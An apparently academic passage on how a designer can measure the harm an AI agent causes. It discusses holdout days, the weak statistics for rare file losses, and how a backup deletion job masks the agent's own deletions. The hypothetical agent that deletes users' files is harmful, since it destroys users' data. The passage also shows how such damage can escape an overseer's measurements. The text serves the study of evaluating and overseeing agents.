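The designer can estimate these losses without a causal model by holding the agent back on randomly chosen days and comparing the outcomes. However, rare harms are hard to detect this way. If users lose files on about 5% of days, and the designer compares 100 days with the agent to 100 without it, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points. The method also covers only the listed outcomes, so an agent could still do other damage.

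Measuring an agent's total effect loses the most information when a backup cause would have produced the same harm. Suppose that over a year the agent deletes 100 files, each at noon, and the job would have deleted 95 of them at five the same day. Measured the morning after each deletion, the agent's total effect for the year is a loss of five files. If the administrators then retire the job and the agent behaves as before, its total effect rises to 100 files a year. That increase would have been hard to predict from the earlier measurements.

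The designer could get that warning by testing the agent on a copy of the drive with the job switched off. But the designer would have to know about the job, and the test wouldn't distinguish the early agent from the late one. With the job off, the file would still be there at five for the late agent to delete, so both agents would have a total effect of one lost file by the next morning. To tell which agent removed a file on a day when the job ran, an investigator would still need a record of which command removed it.
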